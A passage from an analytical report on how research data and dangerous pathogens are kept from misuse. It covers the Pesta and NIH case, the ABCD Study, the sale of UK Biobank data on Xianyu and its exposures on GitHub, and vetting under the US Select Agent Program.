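Pesta disputes most of this. He told NIH that his third request had listed intelligence as a variable of interest, and told the university that his research focus had changed over time. He called the upload an oversight, but said NIH had approved other researchers' use of the same program. He thought he didn't have to report the paper because it came out after the renewal. In Quillette's *And Yet It May or May Not Move* (2022), he called the charge that he used the data for an undisclosed purpose "simply false", pointing to his July 2018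 request to study ancestry and mental health. He also argued that his critics wanted to silence research they considered racist.

The appeals court ruled against Pesta in 2025. It acknowledged one or two procedural shortcomings in the university's investigation, including an apparent failure to pass his questions to the people who had complained. But it found no evidence from which a reasonable jury could conclude that the paper's content had motivated the investigation or the firing. The case was about the university's motives, so the court did not review NIH's findings. In a petition to the Supreme Court, Pesta (2026) described the rules he had allegedly broken as "obscure" and said the university was equally at fault.

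His point about the third request has some merit, because in it he did mention intelligence and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples. But NIH approves projects one at a time, and it held him to the terms of the second request regardless of what he had proposed elsewhere. In the second request he had proposed work on mental health, but his close-out report for it described work on intelligence. The research use statement had not prevented him from getting access, but it allowed NIH to penalise him without proving what he had intended in 2018.

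Enforcement had less effect on Pesta's collaborators than on Pesta, who lost his university job and his access to NIH data. Fuerst had not applied for the data himself, so NIH had little to take away from him. The annual review helped NIH prove the violation, but only after outsiders had read the paper and complained. If the group had kept its results private, those outsiders would have had nothing to complain about. Kirkegaard had suggested keeping results from other datasets private, because unpublished analyses would still let the group "validate our beliefs privately".

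### The ABCD Study

NIH approved Pesta for a second large dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, while it was still investigating his use of the first. The study has followed more than 11,000 American children for about a decade, collecting brain scans, test results and DNA. McIntire reports that the approval came about a year after NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data, and that the agency didn't respond when asked why. NIH had also renewed one of his earlier requests in December 2019.

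According to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the applicant gave misleading information to get the data, and he and his collaborators then broke the terms of the agreement. The letter doesn't include his stated purpose. The study's leaders found out when a researcher told them about social media posts. As with the Philadelphia data, the warning came from someone outside the access system who had seen the results.

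The study's letter says that NIH revoked Pesta's access and told him to delete the data after an investigation confirmed the misuse. According to McIntire, however, NIH imposed the 2021 ban over Pesta's handling of the Philadelphia data, before he had published anything based on ABCD. Either way, the ban didn't stop the research. McIntire counted at least 16 papers on race and intelligence that used the children's data, and a 2024 book by Fuerst and others mentions the study about 200 times. Several co-authors were ineligible for access. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed his data as instructed, but he couldn't say for certain whether Fuerst had copied it from the computer in Pesta's home.

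Pesta denied misleading NIH when McIntire interviewed him. He said that the work was scientifically sound and that he wanted to improve the lives of Black people by finding the cause of gaps in test scores. Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Lasker didn't respond to McIntire's requests for comment.

ABCD scientists object to the claim that they failed to keep the data safe, and ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* sets out to correct statements in the article that they consider misleading. In its answers to participants' questions, the study stresses that names, addresses and other identifying details were never released, and describes the incident as "improper data sharing, access, and analyses". It uses the same distinction to tell families that there was no breach of confidentiality. This is a fair point about privacy, because removing names protected the children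 from being identified. But removing names did not stop someone from using their data for research their families might find abhorrent.

The study's leaders had decided not to tell families about the misuse, partly to avoid distressing them and partly to avoid publicising the papers. Several families told McIntire they would never have agreed to take part if they had known the data could be used this way. A few interviews can't show how many participants feel the same, but they suggest that a low violation rate offers limited reassurance to people whose data was misused.

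McIntire also describes a failed credential check involving the same study. In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and one of the study's directors. NIH says it has made changes to prevent a repeat. The case doesn't appear to be among the violations in GAO's count, none of which involved countries of concern. It also shows the weakness of a rule based on location, since the researcher got access by lying about location.

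### A claim about UK Biobank

The third case is much less certain. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* says that a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. McIntire, citing a Guardian report from the same year, writes that British authorities had blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues from the database because they were "not bona fide researchers".

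The group's claim on film doesn't prove that it had the data, since its members might have exaggerated or confused published results with the underlying records. If the claim was true, they must have found a way around the refusal, perhaps through someone with approved access. The credential check would then have blocked the group's own request without keeping the data from reaching it. Neither account describes an approved application from the group, so there is no research use statement to compare with what it did. Neither reports a sanction beyond the refusal, and a further sanction would be hard to impose on people who had signed nothing. Kirkegaard did not respond to McIntire, so that account doesn't include his side.

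### Monitoring at All of Us

In the Pesta case, NIH lost control of the data once he had downloaded them. NIH's All of Us programme tries to prevent this by keeping researchers' work on its secure platform. The programme conducts random audits and receives alerts about large transfers. According to GAO, it also receives alerts when unidentified or unauthorised users connect from abroad. It can therefore observe some misuse directly, without relying on a published paper or a researcher's admission.

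The platform was less secure than its rules implied. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, tested the controls. Programme policy prohibited users from downloading detailed data about participants, but a user who tried to do so saw a warning and could continue by ticking a box to promise to follow the policy. The organisation running the platform explained that the system couldn't tell what type of data someone was downloading, so it couldn't block only the prohibited kind. The platform therefore relied on an attestation of intent, rather than a technical barrier, to prevent these downloads.

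Controls on foreign access had a similar gap. Staff needed approval before using the system from abroad, but those without it could still log in. They saw a message that the system would restrict their access unless they provided documentation within 24 hours, but could keep working in the meantime. The auditors also found that NIH knew of government concerns about the national security risks of genomic data but hadn't passed them on to the organisation running the platform. That organisation had classified its systems as moderate risk, although the health department's security office wanted high-risk protections for genomic data.

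The auditors showed that a prohibited download was possible but didn't investigate whether anyone had made one. Alerts might have caught a large transfer, but a small file could have attracted less attention. GAO doesn't break down the 40 violations it counted by repository, so readers can't tell from the count whether All of Us had fewer problems than repositories that allow downloads.

NIH accepted all five recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), which closed them as implemented in April 2026. NIH could meet the recommendation on downloads with either a direct control or a "compensating control", meaning another measure that reduces the same risk, so the platform may not block every prohibited download even though the recommendation is closed.

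CDC takes a stricter approach to the restricted genomic data in its national health survey. Researchers can use the data only at a secure location, and staff withhold results that don't match the approved question or could identify someone. This gives CDC much more control over what information leaves the site, but few researchers have used the service. GAO reported that CDC had approved only 12 requests since fiscal 2018. This doesn't prove that the controls deterred researchers, since low demand could have other causes.

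### What NIH has changed

In September 2025, NIH announced common standards for its repositories that include activity logs, audits and stronger proof of identity for researchers and institutions. The security requirements took effect on 25 February 2026. GAO has since closed its recommendation to NIH on monitoring compliance, which it considers implemented, and says that NIH plans to use the records as an audit trail. The equivalent recommendation to CDC was still open in March 2026.

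Better identity checks directly address the fake university affiliation. The logs would have been less useful against Pesta, at least at the point of download, because they would have shown an approved researcher obtaining data he had permission to use. After telling the university that he would use its laptop, he analysed the Philadelphia data on a personal computer, where a repository's logs would not record his activity.

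NIH is also replacing the dbGaP application system. Collaborators at other institutions no longer have to apply separately. They can join the lead researcher's application and sign it, which saves effort and puts the whole team on one record (NIH, 2026). Annual renewal forms have a search tool for finding publications and boxes to show which datasets each one used. This should make missing citations easier to find, but researchers still have to report their own security problems. NIH acknowledges that when researchers don't file these forms, it has less oversight of how they use the data, which could lead to more incidents.

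The ABCD data have moved to a new platform with stricter rules. Applicants must complete training on responsible use and pass a test, and the study requires that they have never misused data or committed scientific misconduct. Training could prevent honest mistakes, but someone who intends to deceive NIH can still pass the test. The rule on past misconduct might not have stopped Pesta, because NIH was still investigating him when he obtained the ABCD data and had not yet found a violation. The rule would have stopped him only if NIH had treated an open investigation as a reason to delay his access.

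NIH's December 2025 proposals would also remove duplicate requirements from its genomic data policy. According to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider, institutions would remain responsible for protecting certain types of data, including genomic data and images of the face or head, even if they hadn't deposited the data in a controlled repository. The rule would therefore cover much of what the ABCD Study collects.

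## What went wrong at UK Biobank?

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. The volunteers agreed to let university and company researchers around the world use their data for health research in the public interest. Like NIH, UK Biobank spent years trusting approved researchers to look after the copies they downloaded. By April 2026 it had moved most of its users to a secure research platform, but that month it learned that people were offering participants' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

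The fullest account comes from UK Biobank (2026), whose board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate. The committee hired an outside risk expert, but all five of its members already served on UK Biobank's board or its committees. Its secretary, UK Biobank's general counsel, was also one of the executives it interviewed.

### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it vetted them, removed names and other direct identifiers from the data, and let them download the rest. Each institution signed a three-year Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended. The committee points out that downloading was normal practice then, and that today's platforms didn't exist.

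To qualify, an institution needed a track record of legitimate health research and had to be based in a country that wasn't under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff checked each researcher's affiliation and ran every name through sanctions software. Once a year, the institution had to confirm that everyone with access was registered and that it was following the agreement. The committee calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they are annual and self-reported. UK Biobank also compared publications with the approved project.

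Over time, researchers could get more data. The first projects received specific data for a specific question, but from 2016–17 UK Biobank also approved exploratory projects that needed broader datasets. Applications from abroad rose substantially. UK Biobank later added whole genome sequences, which take up petabytes and were too large to send out. With £20 million from Wellcome, a research charity, it built its Research Analysis Platform and opened it to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could analyse the sequences only on the platform but could still download most other data, so at that stage the platform did more to handle the data's size than to secure it.

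UK Biobank made the platform the default for everyone in mid-2024, after more than 4,000 projects had already received downloads. UK Biobank's engineers marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers still had to export their results to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had created, and nobody checked the contents. The training and the contract prohibited researchers from exporting participants' records as results, but the software allowed it.

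UK Biobank knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until there was an output check, but it didn't apply that condition to the hospital diagnoses already available. It estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it spent about a year specifying an automated check, which it expected to finish in 2027.

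*Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the British health privacy campaign group medConfidential, had also argued in March that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank claimed to follow that framework, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications. Such a review can reveal that a paper contains too much detail, but not that someone has exported a table of records and never mentioned it in print.

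### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, a researcher who asked to remain anonymous emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned site where people sell things to each other. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

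UK Biobank obtained screenshots and samples, in one case by posing as a buyer. It replaces participants' names with codes, and its analysts could match the codes in the samples to the projects that had received them.

| Hospital whose project UK Biobank identified | What the listing showed or offered | The hospital's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | An unregistered postgraduate researcher used a registered colleague's account, exported the data and offered them for sale |
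| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of a data table | The seller's dataset was not the one that its project had received |
| Tongji Hospital | A data table that included some health outcomes | An unregistered temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account, exported the data and offered them for sale |

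The Beijing case is the least clear. The lead researcher there obtained the dataset from the seller, and UK Biobank matched it to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the identifiers in the listing's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how they got there. According to the committee, UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered data on the platform and then exported them, but the committee describes no such person in the Beijing case.

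A second anonymous informant wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. UK Biobank couldn't tie the informant's sample to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It demanded that the university have the data removed and explain how MUMDATA got them.

The committee warns that its account relies heavily on what the institutions and lead researchers told UK Biobank, which had few ways of checking it. A hospital that expects a ban has a reason to blame a student or temporary worker instead of an approved researcher. The explanations may still be true, and access logs could help test them. UK Biobank has begun to review logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete. UK Biobank doesn't know what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit.

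UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the listings. This is plausible, since Alibaba removed them quickly, but hard to prove because Xianyu doesn't host the data. Sellers deliver it separately, and several listings mentioned a cloud storage service. At least two sellers did hand data over, one to the researcher in Beijing and another to a contractor working for UK Biobank. Both recipients were investigating, but a real customer could presumably have obtained the data the same way.

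The risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip. UK Biobank was already paying a contractor to monitor the internet and the dark web, but none of its monitoring had picked up the listings. As in the Pesta case at NIH, the data's custodian depended on an outsider to notice and report the misuse.

### Which checks failed

UK Biobank checked the credentials of people who applied for access. According to the two hospitals that gave a full explanation, the people who took the data had never applied, so the quality of the vetting made no difference. The weak point was the account login. The platform uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. This can stop someone who has stolen a password, but not someone whose colleague helps them log in. The committee doesn't establish whether the account holders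 knew what was happening. Annual reports can also miss a shared account, because an institution that doesn't know about it will confirm in good faith that everyone with access is registered.

An output check would probably have stopped the exports, because a table with one row per participant is easy to recognise. UK Biobank's platform provider sent alerts about unusual downloads only after they had happened. The committee argues that once an output check is in place, an incident of this kind "should no longer be possible". That seems reasonable for a table covering 500,000 people, but smaller or disguised exports would be harder to catch. The committee also warns that if researchers train an AI model on participants' records, someone could prompt the model to reproduce them. A reviewer looking for rows of data might see nothing wrong with a file of model weights.

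The contract did not prevent the breach, but it gave UK Biobank several remedies. UK Biobank banned the four hospitals in the table, although it may reconsider the bans in the Beijing case when its investigation ends. It also ordered Second Xiangya to delete the data, including copies the project had downloaded in earlier years, and the lead researcher has confirmed the deletion. These penalties affect everyone at the hospital who uses UK Biobank, so institutions have a strong reason to stop staff from sharing accounts. But the temporary employee, like Fuerst in the NIH case, had no access of their own to lose.

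UK Biobank had no contract with Alibaba or with the sellers as such. It wrote to Alibaba and hired a Chinese law firm to send takedown notices, then asked the British government for help on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings it had reported to the government seemed to have gone. Alibaba also removed a few new listings that appeared later, and it now searches automatically for others. Punishing the sellers may depend on criminal law. UK Biobank had reported the incident to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. The ICO's criminal investigators are now examining whether a third party broke the Data Protection Act. UK Biobank also notified the Charity Commission and the ethics committee that oversees its research.

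### Participants' data on GitHub

The Xianyu sellers took data deliberately, but researchers had also been publishing participants' data by accident, mainly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Many journals ask scientists to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded data with it. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Guardian. The Guardian found dozens of exposures, including a file containing millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants.

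*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, by Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the best public count of the takedown notices UK Biobank has sent to GitHub. By 23 April 2026, the day the Xianyu listings became public, it had sent 110 notices, covering 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers.

This count of notices leaves out researchers who removed the data when UK Biobank asked. UK Biobank describes such exposures as rare, while Rocher says that the data leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year. The two descriptions are compatible, because 170 developers would be less than 1% of the more than 20,000 scientists who have had access, but a single careless upload can expose data on most participants.

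The notices rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which websites generally remove material when a copyright owner complains, to avoid liability for it. The Material Transfer Agreement binds the researcher's institution but not GitHub, which never signed it. Although copyright is an odd tool for protecting medical records, a DMCA notice gives GitHub a reason to act without having to decide whether coded health records count as personal data or find out who uploaded them.

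UK Biobank often couldn't find out either. According to medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), UK Biobank has admitted that it sends legal notices when it has tried and failed to identify and contact the researcher. medConfidential infers that UK Biobank doesn't know who its users are. That inference is a little too strong, because a GitHub username may not reveal a registered researcher's real name, and some researchers may have ignored the emails. Either way, UK Biobank can't enforce a contract until it knows which institution to hold responsible.

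The copyright claim is also limited because copyright doesn't protect bare facts, such as a diagnosis and its date, although it can protect the way someone has selected and arranged them. Rocher observes that the notices often target particular files instead of whole repositories, possibly to support the infringement claim. A notice also can't recover copies that others have already made.

UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* is meant to close these gaps. Researchers had until 30 April 2026 to search their old code for participants' data and to register their accounts on GitHub and similar sites, which should make future uploads easier to trace. They must also run a checking tool before publishing anything new. UK Biobank searches the main sites every day. Its software scans every past version of each file for identifiers, because deleting a file from the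 current version of a repository leaves it in the history. An AI system then reads the suspicious repositories to judge whether the data are real. UK Biobank says it finds exposures within 24 hours, which is much faster than waiting for a journalist to find them but still leaves time for someone to copy the data.

### Copies that UK Biobank can't recall

The Oversight Committee traces the GitHub problem to the years when UK Biobank let researchers download data. If the data had stayed on the platform, researchers would have had no participants' files to upload by mistake. Before August 2024, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies, even though their contracts had expired. Another 200 or so had exemptions that let them keep downloading after the rules changed, mostly until the end of 2026. The committee says some institutions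 may also have taken data off the platform despite the ban, but it does not estimate how many.

UK Biobank can't tell from confirmations alone whether an institution has deleted the data. If an institution hasn't confirmed deletion, the researcher may have deleted everything and moved on, or nobody may have read the reminder. If it has confirmed, copies may still exist, because UK Biobank can't see every laptop and backup. The Material Transfer Agreement allows UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee wants it to audit a selection chosen by risk. An audit can show whether an institution keeps good records and has cleared its main servers, but it can't rule out a copy on a memory stick.

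About 1,200 projects still had permission to hold downloaded data in April 2026, and the last of them should finish a year later. Closing the platform did not affect these copies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher called tracking down the downloads "an enormous task" and said it was too late for data already leaked online.

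### Trust, and whether anyone can identify the participants

Supporters and critics of UK Biobank largely agree that it relied on trust, but they disagree about how much harm was likely to follow. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses the data, praised the committee's work and said that preventing downloads would fix a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust".

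UK Biobank's main defence is that researchers never receive names, addresses, full dates of birth or NHS numbers. Its chief executive told participants in March that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" (*A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*). UK Biobank has also denied that the race-science group obtained its data.

UK Biobank's word "unwillingly" excludes a volunteer whom the Guardian identified in a test, because the volunteer had agreed to take part. The volunteer gave a reporter only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, which were enough to pick out their hospital records in a leaked file. A relative, colleague or former partner might already know both facts.

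In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley accuse UK Biobank of playing down the privacy risk. BMJ Group published the editorial on 14 April, the same day as the tip about Xianyu. Rocher and Morley point out that a combination of ordinary details is often unique to one person, even in an incomplete dataset. For that reason, the ICO treats data as personal if someone could use public sources and standard investigative techniques to identify people in it.

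Both sides can be right about the facts. UK Biobank may well know of no case in which a stranger identified a participant against their will, but it would learn of one only if the victim or the person responsible reported it. Someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to do so. The committee accepts that re-identification is possible, though not easy, and that research on the risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour".

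Rocher and Morley are more worried that people will stop sharing data. The care.data plan to collect English patients' records in one database collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of some uses of their data. The reaction at UK Biobank has been much smaller so far. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 participants the charity could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier news coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 withdrawals. People who joined a study twenty years ago are probably more committed to it than the average patient, so these numbers are a poor guide to how the public would react.

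### What the committee recommended

The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank has agreed to carry out all of them. Two concern its response to the incident. The full board didn't learn of the listings until a week after the tip, so the committee recommended that serious incidents reach a board committee within 24 hours. It also recommended that UK Biobank be able to contact every participant on the same day, because the last letters to participants went out on 7 May, two weeks after the news broke.

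Three of the recommendations concern access directly. UK Biobank will stop any further export of participants' records, remove as many downloaded copies as it can, and review its whole approval process, including whether to use tougher sanctions. Another two cover security more generally, with an outside review of its systems and a permanent team to look for misuse and leaked data. The last two are to research the risk of re-identification and to have the board decide again how much risk to accept.

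Some critics think this doesn't go far enough. Rocher prefers systems such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and the records stay within the health service. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, thinks the recommendations may be too strong. Her field develops new ways to analyse scans, which can take months of computing that she says isn't feasible on the platform. She told the Science Media Centre that this work would stop if UK Biobank ended the exemptions for it. Thomas acknowledges that she has a professional interest in keeping the exemptions, but the drawback is real, because a platform restricts honest researchers to the tools it supports and some research needs other tools.

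### What the closure cost

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. It terminated every running analysis. In the email, it predicted that access would return in early May, which the committee later called unrealistic.

Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones on funded projects. Complaints were few at first, with 97 messages about the incident in the first two weeks, compared with the usual 750 or so messages a week on all subjects. By June, Thomas said work had "ground to a halt" for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, warned that the harm from restricting data is real but rarely visible, because it takes the form of delayed discoveries. Nobody has estimated how much research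 was lost because of the closure. UK Biobank covered the researchers' storage charges. It has also paused new data releases, and the next is due in the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

UK Biobank had put off manual checks because they would need more than 80 staff. Because it had no checks at all, it then had to close the platform to everyone, including the majority of users who had done nothing wrong. With hindsight, a slower service with a limit on downloads might have been less disruptive than a complete stop. That comparison depends on how likely a breach seemed in 2024, but UK Biobank had already ranked the loss or publication of its data as its highest strategic risk.

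### New guidance and a slow reopening

When a minister announced the breach to the House of Commons on 23 April, he called it "an unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data and of participants' trust, and promised new guidance on the control of data from research studies (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). On 2 July the government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), which applies to holders of human genomic data that receive government funding. It sets out how they should decide who gets access, which existing rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad.

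The guidance states what the government expects and refers to existing security requirements. Its scope is also narrower than the breach. The Xianyu listings that UK Biobank has described involved tables of health data. Whole genome sequences, the most detailed genetic data UK Biobank holds, were never available to download. Separate government standards for secure research platforms will matter more for preventing another export, and the committee wants UK Biobank's platform to meet them.

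In the summer, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers to expect a phased return from September and gave every project a six-month extension. At first, users would be able to analyse data but not download results. Manual output checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated system by early 2027. Starting with no downloads avoids the need for 80 reviewers, but researchers can't take away the results they need for a paper.

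The platform had not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for reopening. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve. Each project and institution also had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data. The last condition gives UK Biobank some leverage over the 700 institutions that hadn't confirmed deletion, at least those that want to keep using its data.

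On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies when the Chinese business news outlet Caixin published *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) on 13 November. By the start of December, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* was inviting researchers to a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening" and what they would be able to take off the platform. The invitation gives no reopening date. It suggests that a return was close or had begun, but it isn't clear that any researcher had regained access by early December, more than seven months after the closure.

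## Does vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens work?

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris bought three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland supplier of microbes for research. Harris inspected wells and tanks for a food testing laboratory in Ohio. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reported that he falsely claimed to own a laboratory and used his employer's certification without permission. According to *Terrorist Access to Biologic Agents*, he also presented himself as a member of the American Society of Microbiology. The supplier accepted these credentials without establishing that he was entitled to use them.

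The supplier became suspicious only after sending the vials, when Harris telephoned to ask about them. It consulted CDC, and investigators found the vials in the glove compartment of his car. In *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the record of a House Committee on Commerce hearing, an FBI official explains that Harris had broken no law by possessing plague bacteria or keeping them in his car. Prosecutors had to charge him with wire fraud for misusing a laboratory's registration number.

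Harris said he wanted to develop a cure for plague, but investigators found a document describing him as a lieutenant in the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of known cases, reports that he received 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service. The FBI arrested him again in 1998 on suspicion of having military-grade anthrax. The accusation was dropped when the material turned out to be a vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped*.

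The plague case helped persuade Congress to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A CDC rule (1996) required laboratories to register before sending or receiving them. The sender and recipient also had to complete a transfer form with their registration numbers, according to HHS, the US health department (1999).

The rule still covered only transfers. People who already had a select agent when the rule took effect in April 1997, or who grew one from a natural source, didn't have to tell anyone. The chairman of the 1999 hearing said that about 120 facilities had registered, although officials had expected 200 to 300, and that CDC had inspected roughly a dozen. Laboratories had no duty to report a theft. Even a convicted felon could legally keep anthrax at home unless the government could prove intent to use it as a weapon.

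Congress closed most of these gaps after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. It barred certain categories of people from possessing select agents, and in 2002 it required any laboratory that possessed them to register. The new system took effect in February 2003.

### How the Select Agent Program works

CDC and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Its 2024 annual report, published in September 2025, describes the process and gives the latest full set of figures.

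An institution submits a form that lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. It must also name a responsible official, who has the authority to make the institution follow the rules and is the programme's main contact. Inspectors visit the site to verify the information before the programme issues a certificate. The institution must normally renew its registration every three years, and needs approval for changes such as a new agent or laboratory. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions held registrations.

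The FBI then runs a security risk assessment, an electronic search of records, on each person who needs access. The assessment is valid for three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. The refusal rate was about 0.4%, which is approximate because one person can receive approval at several institutions.

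Each transfer needs separate permission, and the recipient must be registered for the agent. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers, including 75 from unregistered senders. These senders were either shipping the agent to the US from abroad or had found it in a sample from a patient or animal. A few especially risky experiments also need the programme's approval in advance, though most oversight of risky research falls under other rules.

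The Federal Select Agent Program continues to inspect institutions after registration, sometimes without warning. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It checks institutions directly at a much higher rate than NIH does, although it has far fewer to inspect. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, according to its later summary.

Someone repeating Harris's scheme today would need more than a borrowed number. He would need a registered institution to add him to its list, a clean FBI search and approval for the transfer.

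### Legal bars and judgements about people

The FBI search shows whether someone belongs to a category that the law excludes, but not whether they are trustworthy or what they intend to do. The reasons for the 18 refusals in 2024 show how specific the categories are.

| Reason for refusal | People |
|---|---|
| In the US illegally | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
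| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | 3 |
| Adjudicated as a "mental defective", the law's term | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

Four of the 18 people refused appealed, and all four lost. The Federal Select Agent Program (2024) reported 17 refusals in the previous year, so the total is fairly stable. None of these categories directly concerns biological weapons, and the programme doesn't claim that the people it refused meant any harm, so the 18 refusals shouldn't be counted as prevented attacks.

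The low refusal rate is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nearly everyone who works with pathogens is suitable, that institutions reject doubtful candidates before nominating them, or that people who expect to fail don't apply. Fixed categories let applicants find out what would disqualify them, and give officials little room to reject someone because of a vague suspicion or a dislike of their opinions. But belonging to a white supremacist group is not in itself a bar. Harris's wire fraud conviction would exclude him now because of the maximum sentence for the offence, but that ground would not have applied before he committed the fraud.

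Under the U.S. Code, the government has some discretion and can refuse access to someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. This helps only if an agency already suspects that person.

Since a 2012 revision of the rules, institutions have had to assess the suitability of each person who will handle "Tier 1" agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. They must do this before granting access and keep monitoring the person afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. In 2024, 119 institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents. Continuous monitoring can pick up changes that a one-off approval misses, but a supervisor may be reluctant to endanger a colleague's career by reporting odd behaviour.

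### Why most reported incidents are accidents

Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release means that someone may have been exposed at work or that the agent got past the equipment meant to contain it. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts.

A typical release is a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases. Many hospital laboratories handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it, and discover later that staff should have worn more protection. Laboratories offered medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after releases, 876 of whom worked at unregistered laboratories. Nobody became ill. Vetting could hardly have prevented these exposures, because nobody had yet identified the samples as dangerous.

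In one of the nine losses, the laboratory found the missing material. The programme attributes the other eight to poor record-keeping, such as using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. It told the FBI about all nine losses and five other security matters, including a trespasser who didn't reach the registered area, a suspected phishing email and a former employee associated with a loss.

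HHS and USDA received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, and 282 in 2024 alone. The increase may reflect more complete reporting, so it does not show that laboratories have become more dangerous.

A lack of reported thefts is weaker evidence that vetting works than it seems. An inventory can show that a whole vial has disappeared, but bacteria multiply, so a member of staff could take a trace from a vial and grow it elsewhere without changing the inventory. In this respect, stealing a pathogen is more like copying a computer file than taking an object.

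### Penalties, and the prosecution of Thomas Butler

The programme usually tries to correct problems before punishing anyone. An institution with serious failings can agree to a corrective action plan, and two had such plans in 2024. If the failings endanger health or security, the programme can suspend all or part of an institution's registration, or revoke it. It did neither in 2024, but it referred one institution to USDA investigators over its inventory and records, which could lead to a fine. Since 2015 it has referred between zero and seven institutions a year for possible penalties.

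The law sets maximum civil penalties of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation, and an institution can face several at once. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 for failing to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in its laboratory in 2006, and that others had been exposed to Q fever. CDC suspended the university's select agent research in 2007, after a watchdog group obtained records of the infection. As with the misuse of NIH and UK Biobank data, the authorities learned of the problem from an outsider.

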